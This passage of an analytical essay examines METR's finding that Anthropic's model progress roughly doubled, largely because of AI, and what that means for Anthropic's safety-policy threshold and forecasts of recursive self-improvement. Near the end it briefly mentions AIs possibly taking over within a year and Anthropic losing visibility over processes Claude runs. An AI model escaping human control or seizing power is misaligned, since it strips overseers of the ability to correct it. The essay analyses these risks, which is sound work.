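METR could include it, along with other internal models. Mowshowitz writes that the recent internal models raise the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in the system card for a Haiku model (one of Anthropic's small models), to about 1.9. Brinsa reports that the internal models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

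They don't rule out a mixture of a one-time jump and a steeper slope. In dprkay's view, METR's data are inconsistent with a jump alone but fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. If that is right, Anthropic is still improving its models considerably faster than it used to, but it hasn't doubled its pace, and part of last year's gain won't recur.

The internal models may also add less evidence than they appear to. Model 2 and Model 3 Early have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay infers that each came from the same pretraining run as its public counterpart. Two versions of one model share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so they provide less evidence of a trend than two models that Anthropic trained separately.

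### Anthropic and the other developers

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

An invented example shows why it matters which of these is right. Suppose Anthropic had the best model of any company in March 2024 and October 2026, but was four points behind a rival in October 2025. If Anthropic's scores rose by 15 points a year until October 2025 and by 29 points a year after that, the best score from any company rose by about 17.5 points a year and then by 25. The rate of improvement therefore rose by a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic's models but only 1.4 for the industry's best model.

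If Anthropic was behind in October 2025 only because its earlier models had scored lower in testing than they should have, its true earlier rate was 17.5 points a year and its true acceleration is 1.4. If the rival was ahead only because it had tuned its model to the tests, its lead is weak evidence of the model's ability, and 1.9 is the better estimate of Anthropic's acceleration.

The rival could also have actually been ahead. Anthropic's speedup would then be real, but partly a result of catching up. Catching up is easier than leading because a company can see from its competitors' products what is possible. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

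### METR's overall judgment

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. METR did not calculate this range from the benchmark scores, and it reflects other evidence the team saw, so Mowshowitz's term for it, "confidence interval", is too precise.

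Cotra describes the redacted material as a wide range of other supporting evidence for acceleration. METR wrote that it could describe the important redactions at least in outline, so readers know roughly what kinds of evidence the team used, but not whether it pointed to a factor of 1.5, 2 or 2.5. The public benchmark results alone would justify a lower and less confident estimate than METR's. The 1.4 from all developers, dprkay's 1.63 and most of the lower half of the 1.1 to 2.9 range are well short of 2. The case for a doubling depends on either the main AECI fit being right or the redacted evidence being strong.

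Bot Mutiny reports that METR is uncertain about the link between this estimate and broader real-world ability. Claude's weaker results on open-ended research are some reason to think that judgment is improving more slowly than the index. But those results may reflect a low current level rather than slow progress, and METR hasn't published a comparable trend for tasks like Sunlight.

### Ruling out training compute

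Besides AI, the most obvious explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic began to train its models with much more compute. Compute had been growing for years, but steady growth can't explain an acceleration. Suppose each doubling of training compute adds about the same number of points. A company that quadruples its compute every year then gains the same number of points from compute every year. To gain points faster, it would have to more than quadruple its compute each year.

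Outsiders had some reason to suspect this. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. More revenue means more money for chips. But Todd notes that Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth sped up partly because Anthropic had become a larger part of the total, which could happen even if Anthropic's own revenue was growing no faster than before.

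METR had Anthropic's records of training compute, so it didn't have to guess from revenue. Lorica, Bot Mutiny and Brinsa all report that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is METR's firmest conclusion about the cause, and the one that company records are best suited to settle.

It does not cover every use of compute, though. If Anthropic bought many more chips for testing ideas, its researchers could have run more experiments even while final training runs grew at the usual pace. That would speed up progress without help from AI.

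### What happened in late 2025

METR thought that factors other than AI, perhaps including hiring, probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that it was fairly confident something other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but believed its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

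AI progress has accelerated sharply before without much help from AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the public index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent, in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration in the index roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with the leading labs' growing focus on reinforcement learning. Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code at the time, so automated research can hardly have been the reason.

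A new training method can apparently make the benchmark trend almost twice as steep by itself, so a doubling is weaker evidence that AI sped up progress. But the earlier speedup also makes the recent one more impressive, because METR's earlier period began in March 2024 and so consists almost entirely of the faster progress that came with reasoning models.

The cause of an acceleration can change while the acceleration continues. Suppose that in late 2025 Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, mostly because of a new training method. A year later it has used up the easiest gains from that method, and without AI its rate would have fallen to 1.2 times the old one. If the rate is still twice the old one, AI must be making up the difference.

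This explanation requires AI's contribution to grow about as fast as the other contributions fade. That would be a coincidence, but not an absurd one, since Anthropic's staff handed Claude much more of their work during 2026. If the other factors had kept their full strength while AI's help grew, the company should have sped up further during the year. A single straight line through the scores since October 2025 would not show such a speedup, or a dip in the middle of the period.

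### The 80 per cent

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, "perhaps ≈80%" of it. METR described this estimate as substantially uncertain, and Brinsa calls it subjective. Cotra, who had only the public report, writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

Ruling out training compute makes AI a more likely explanation, but it isn't enough to produce a figure like 80 per cent. METR would also have needed to estimate how fast Anthropic would be improving its models without AI, which nobody can observe. An evaluator could try to work this out from estimates of how much AI speeds up each kind of work, or by comparing the company's algorithmic progress before and after it adopted coding agents. METR reviewed speedup analyses and estimates of algorithmic progress, but readers can't tell how it used them or whether they gave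 similar results.

The 80 per cent applies to the increase in the rate, so it does not mean that AI does 80 per cent of the research. If Anthropic's rate has gone from 1 to 2, AI is responsible for 0.8 of the extra 1, and AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8. If the causes are instead treated as multiplying each other, AI contributes a factor of 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes about 1.15. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, similarly takes METR's estimates to mean that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

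That figure is uncertain because both of METR's estimates are uncertain. With the same 80 per cent share, a total acceleration of 1.3 would imply a factor of about 1.2 from AI, and a total of 3 would imply about 2.4. If AI accounted for only half of a doubling, its factor would be 1.4.

METR listed several ways it could be wrong, which Bot Mutiny summarises. The true acceleration could be higher than METR thinks if, for example, AI is closer to automating research than it appears. It could be lower if factors other than AI matter more, or if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. The saturated benchmarks could mislead in either direction. If several new models score close to 100 per cent, the index may miss real progress or make small differences look like large gains in ability.

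METR's guess about AI's share is reasonable, and the people who made it had seen the best evidence available. But outsiders have less reason to be confident in the 80 per cent figure than in the doubling, because at least part of the evidence for the doubling is public.

### What Anthropic has estimated

Anthropic's public estimates have changed quickly. In its August Risk Report, which covered its models as of 15 July, the company wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic said the threshold had not yet been met, but that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. One reason, according to Benzinga (2026), was that its most concrete tests of what models could do had begun to saturate.

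METR thought this understated the acceleration, which it had calculated as 1.97 from figures in the private version. If Anthropic was worried about precision, it could have published a rough figure without giving a competitor much help.

The criticism is more about the wording than the conclusion. In its review, METR called it only plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, and Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

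The next estimates were in system cards. Mowshowitz gives the one for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, as at least 1.5, and the one for the Haiku model as about 1.7. "At least 1.5" is a lower bound and is compatible with August's 1.97, so these figures and METR's 1.9 don't form a single series that fell in September and then rose. The Haiku figure and METR's 1.9 are the easiest to compare, and the difference between them comes from adding newer internal models. A few models can move the estimate this much within weeks, which is another reason to treat it as approximate.

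Anthropic made its most consequential statements in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and revised them twice in about two weeks. In the original *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, Zinner reports, it added that this had already happened. In that version, Anthropic also stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy.

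On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic filed another amendment, saying it had now "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current ones. It also removed its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

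Companies list many unlikely dangers in the risk sections of a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the October warning was weak evidence that Anthropic had noticed anything. The November statement is stronger evidence because it reports a decision the company had made, and a company that sells shares can be liable for false statements in its prospectus.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

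The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. A model that could replace the company's research staff would meet the policy's threshold for automated R&D, but Anthropic doesn't think Mythos 5.2 is close to that. The 10 November determination is about the pace of progress instead.

Anthropic defines a doubling as "as much progress in one year" as it would see in two at the baseline rate. It had clarified this part of the policy in April, after readers pointed out that the original wording could be clearer. According to Zinner, three other conditions must also hold: the pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help; automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling; and the trend, if it continues, must seem likely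 to lead to even greater acceleration.

METR's findings fit some of these conditions better than others. A share of 80 per cent is clearly a substantial part. The policy doesn't require AI to double the pace alone, so the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues calculate would be enough if the total were a factor of 2. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

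The baseline is a bigger problem. METR compared the recent rate with Anthropic's average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have included a slow stretch, whereas the policy refers to the fastest extended progress. If Anthropic's models had improved by 18 points a year in their best sustained period, the recent rate of 29 points a year would be only 1.6 times as fast. Cotra includes the stricter baseline in a summary of the policy and still concludes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. That may well be right, but the 1.9 figure alone doesn't establish it.

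Anthropic can also meet the threshold if it expects a doubling it has not yet observed. This part of the policy makes sense, because benchmark scores reflect research done months earlier. If Anthropic waited until the scores clearly showed a doubling, its researchers might already be working much faster than that. The company acknowledges in the prospectus that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators".

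The day before it announced its determination to investors, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the filing reflects the progress Anthropic expects from its research as a whole. Telling the public this way was still confusing, and anyone who read only the system card would have misunderstood the company's position.

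According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. It does not oblige the company to stop or slow its research. The plans Zinner describes include recording all critical AI development activity and using AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. Anthropic also plans to test systematically whether its models are aligned, and wants its internal teams to become better at finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. The policy contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them by itself.

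These plans address a real problem. Anthropic warned investors that as Claude does more of the work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where people find them hard to understand and control. A complete record would help, but someone or something would still have to understand it.

Anthropic said in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it planned "to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration", and said in the prospectus that further reports would follow. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic updated that page on 2 December and still listed the July version of the policy as current.

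Zinner also notes that Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Outsiders could later check a forecast that gave a number and a date.

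## Why a large personal speedup yields a smaller gain in progress

Anthropic's staff estimate that Claude makes them about 12 times faster, while METR thinks the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as before. Both could be true, since faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and the models also improve because Anthropic trains them with more compute, which Claude doesn't supply.

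### Waiting for the run

In a hypothetical example, an experiment takes two days to code and three days to run. If Claude makes the coding 12 times faster, the whole experiment takes about 3.2 days instead of five, which is about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 1.67 times as fast, because the run would still take three days.

But researchers can code the next experiment while the first one is running. Given enough chips, a researcher without Claude can start an experiment every two days, with an average of 1.5 running at once. With Claude, the same researcher can start six a day and have 18 running at once. That is 12 times as many experiments, and it takes 12 times as much compute. If the researcher's share of the chips only quadruples, they can run only four times as many experiments. If it stays the same, they can't run any more than before, even with Claude.

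Running more experiments at once also means starting some before others have finished. This works well for ten unrelated ideas. But when the best second experiment depends on the result of the first, the researcher must wait three days or guess, and wrong guesses waste compute.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a blog post about METR's report, quotes one staff member as saying people could "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". The site carries a warning that it may contain errors, but both remarks fit the interviewee's story about skipped experiments.

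Extra labour still helps when chips are scarce. Researchers with time to spare can choose their experiments more carefully, stop failing runs early or rewrite a training program so that it needs less compute. But each extra hour will probably help less than the last.

### Cotra's model

Cotra starts from the doubling and calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to produce it. In Cotra's model, a company's capabilities depend on its effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by its software efficiency. Anthropic has sometimes called improvements in this efficiency "compute multipliers".

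Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their doublings add. Suppose Anthropic's training compute and software efficiency each used to double twice a year, giving four doublings of effective compute. Progress at twice that rate would require eight doublings a year. If training compute still doubles only twice, software efficiency has to double six times, which is three times its earlier rate. Cotra puts this multiple at roughly 2.5 to 3. The lower figure would be right if software had accounted for two thirds of the earlier growth instead of half.

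Finding better software takes both labour and experiment compute. Cotra combines them with a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use to describe how two inputs jointly produce an output. If the inputs matter equally, each has an exponent of one half:

rate of software progress = constant × labour^½ × experiment compute^½

Doubling both research labour and experiment compute doubles the rate of progress. If compute only grows as it would have anyway, researchers have to work four times as fast to double the rate, and nine times as fast to triple it.

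The requirement is lower if AI caused only 80 per cent of the acceleration, as METR guessed. AI then has to raise the pace from four doublings a year to 7.2. Training compute accounts for two of these and software for the other 5.2, which is 2.6 times as many as before. Squaring 2.6 gives about 6.8 for labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about both the speedup and AI's share by using a range of 2 to 3 for software, which gives 4 to 9 for labour.

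If researchers really did work 12 times as fast, as the polls indicate, software would improve about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress would be about 2.2 times as fast. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) compares this to Los Alamos, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time, because they also had to wait for factories to produce enough uranium and plutonium.

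### Ideas get harder to find

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Cotra argues that growth in staff and compute used to make up for this. If software now improves about three times as fast, Anthropic uses up the easy ideas about three times as fast, while its human workforce grows at roughly the old rate. AI's help therefore has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the necessary speedup may be about tenfold, though it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

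The size of this correction depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how long AI has been speeding up the search. Suppose that each year of progress at the old pace doubles the research effort needed for the next improvement. If software has been improving 2.6 times as fast for three months, Anthropic is 4.8 months ahead of where it would have been, and the next improvement takes about 1.3 times as much effort. If the extra effort has to come entirely from labour, Anthropic needs about 1.7 times as much labour, which raises the labour requirement from 6.8 to about 12. After six months at the same pace, the requirement is about 20.

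The answer of 12 comes from two made-up numbers, and similarly reasonable choices would have given 9 or 25. Its match with the polls is therefore less impressive than it looks.

### How firm the assumptions are

Nobody knows precisely how much of the earlier progress came from software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. Before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, the necessary labour speedup would be about 18 instead of 6.8 if software supplied only a quarter of Anthropic's earlier growth, and about 4 if it supplied three quarters.

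It may be impossible to separate software progress cleanly from growth in training compute. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain could come from a few changes that help more as companies train larger models. Suppose a new method saves no compute on a small model but cuts the compute needed to train a very large one by nine tenths. As the company scales up, its software will seem to get more efficient every year, although nobody has discovered anything new. Faster researchers can't speed up that part of the gain. Epoch AI also thinks most software progress may come from better data. This is less of a problem for Cotra's model, because Claude can probably do much of the work of improving data.

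The equal exponents are a guess too. Ryan Greenblatt's version of the model uses an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which lowers the required speedup from 6.8 times to about 5.7. If labour's exponent were a third, researchers would have to work about 18 times as fast.

The Cobb-Douglas function may also have the wrong form. It implies that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. With equal exponents, researchers who were 10,000 times faster would improve software 100 times as fast on the same chips. But in the five-day experiment, if the runs had to happen one after another, faster coding could never produce a gain of more than 1.67. So even if the function is roughly right for a speedup of 5, it could be badly wrong for one of 500.

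Cotra's calculation also assumes that experiment compute hasn't grown unusually fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably has, because a company has a strong incentive to give more chips to researchers who become much more productive. If labour and experiment compute both rise by a factor of 2.6, software progress does too. Anthropic's researchers would then only need to be 2.6 times as fast, and the poll results would be far too high.

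METR attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's exponents to divide that share into 44 percentage points for labour and 36 for compute. This split is debatable. If Anthropic added the chips only because Claude had given its researchers so much more to test, it is reasonable to credit AI with the whole 80 per cent, since the company would not have sped up as much without it. But the company would not have sped up as much without the chips either. That is more useful for a regulator to know, and Tadepalli concludes that the case for limiting the compute that companies use for research is stronger than it seemed.

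The argument's weakness is that it infers what Anthropic did from what the company had reason to do. Taking extra chips from customers or from training the next model becomes more costly as the company takes more. Barlark says Tadepalli assumes a constant cost for additional compute and concedes that this is likely false. The more steeply the cost rises, the less compute Anthropic would have added and the more of the progress should be attributed to labour. The company's records could settle the question, but the published figures don't show how its experiment compute has grown.

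### How much the match with the polls proves

Cotra is surprised by how closely the required speedup of about 10 matches the staff's figure of 12. The match answers the objection that the poll result of 12 must be absurd because the company has only doubled its pace. It is much weaker evidence that 12 is correct, because the model's result can be anything from about 3 to more than 20, depending on the assumptions. The model would therefore have seemed to confirm a poll result of 5 or 15 as well.

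The staff and Cotra probably aren't measuring the same thing either. Cotra's figure measures the speedup across everything a researcher does, including reading, talking and thinking, whereas some staff may have counted code they would not have bothered to write by hand.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides a rough independent check. It describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Everyone had the same task, so extra work that Claude made easy could not inflate the figure.

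The pilot compares two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. Greenblatt's estimates from early 2026, when Opus 4.6 was new, provide that comparison. They put the speedup in research engineering at about 1.4 to 1.6. Multiplying the midpoint, 1.5, by the pilot's ratio of 1.8 gives a speedup of 2.7 for Fable 5. The polls suggest that Anthropic's best internal model in October was about twice as helpful as Mythos 5. If Fable 5 is about as helpful as Mythos 5, the speedup from the October model was a little over 5.

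This estimate is crude. One of its three factors is an informed guess, and another still depends on the polls, though only on their trend. The pilot also used a single optimisation task, the kind of work Claude does best. Still, 5 seems more believable than 12 for the work as a whole, and it is close to what the model requires if AI caused 80 per cent of a doubling and ideas have not yet become much harder to find. A somewhat smaller acceleration, or some extra experiment compute, would close the remaining gap.

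### Whether the gain will compound

If Claude helps Anthropic build a better Claude, the better model should speed up the research further. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how fast research gets harder.

Suppose one step of improvement takes a year. The improved model triples the company's total research effort, but the next step is twice as hard. The second step then takes eight months, the third takes a little over five, and the steps keep getting shorter. If the model only doubles the effort and the next step is three times as hard, the second step takes 18 months and the third takes 27. In Cotra's model, tripling the effort without unusual growth in experiment compute requires nine times as much labour, so Claude's help has to grow very quickly for the steps to get shorter.

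In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks this loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings show that the first stage is much stronger than he had expected and the third a little stronger. He also thinks compute could still become a hard limit on the second stage, but that a twofold speedup from extra labour rules out the view that it already was one.

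That conclusion depends on the premise that only labour sped up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but if Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, Anthropic avoided the bottleneck partly by adding chips. The company would then have to keep adding them, and it can't buy and install chips as fast as it can start more copies of Claude.

METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next 12 months. The forecasts depend heavily on this finding, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. According to Barlark, Tadepalli accepts what METR said about experiment compute but thinks it is true because Anthropic can scale up that compute. The finding doesn't predict how large the further acceleration will be. Progress could go from 2 times the old pace to 2.5 times without contradicting METR, and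 that would fall well short of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it far exceeds human ability.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz similarly says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and notes that the present twofold pace is already several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He lists ways the extrapolation could turn out wrong, including undiscovered bottlenecks and a decision by the companies to stop. The extrapolation is still worth taking seriously, because the usual reason for dismissing it was that AI had not yet sped up AI research very much.

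Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used several methods to forecast when a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the best human researchers and no AI. If progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating, this would happen by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from the staff's estimates of their own speedup gives mid-2028, though the group notes that these estimates may be too high. All the forecasters now expect this to happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only an even chance of happening before 2029.

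The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the group's more detailed model, restricted to the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had assigned less than a 4 per cent chance to a speedup that large. Either the model was wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and by keeping only the histories that match the estimate, the group assumes that the model was wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3. At that level AI's contribution would be about 1.2, and there would be much less reason to expect such an early date. The forecasts also became later when the group required the speedup to have been 1.2 in May.

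Other people shortened their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. These forecasts don't independently confirm one another, because many were made in response to the same METR report. If the redacted evidence is weaker than METR thought, several of them would have to be lengthened again at the same time.

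Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defended a forecast of slower AI progress in a discussion with Kokotajlo on 27 November, hosted by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Patel describes their main disagreement as the chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 makes AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts it at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

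Erdil accepts that AI can speed up research. He doubts that better software alone, with a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed data from outside the models, can sustain the loop through many orders of magnitude, and he thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that it can. METR's assessment doesn't test this directly, since Anthropic's training compute grew throughout the period and its experiment compute may have grown even faster. A doubling under those conditions is compatible with a loop that would run for years on fixed chips and with one that would soon stall.

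Davidson's position is between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's. He considers the evidence for an intelligence explosion real but not overwhelming, and expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if the gains don't compound. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities is not huge, and that a 20 per cent chance is high enough that a plan is needed.
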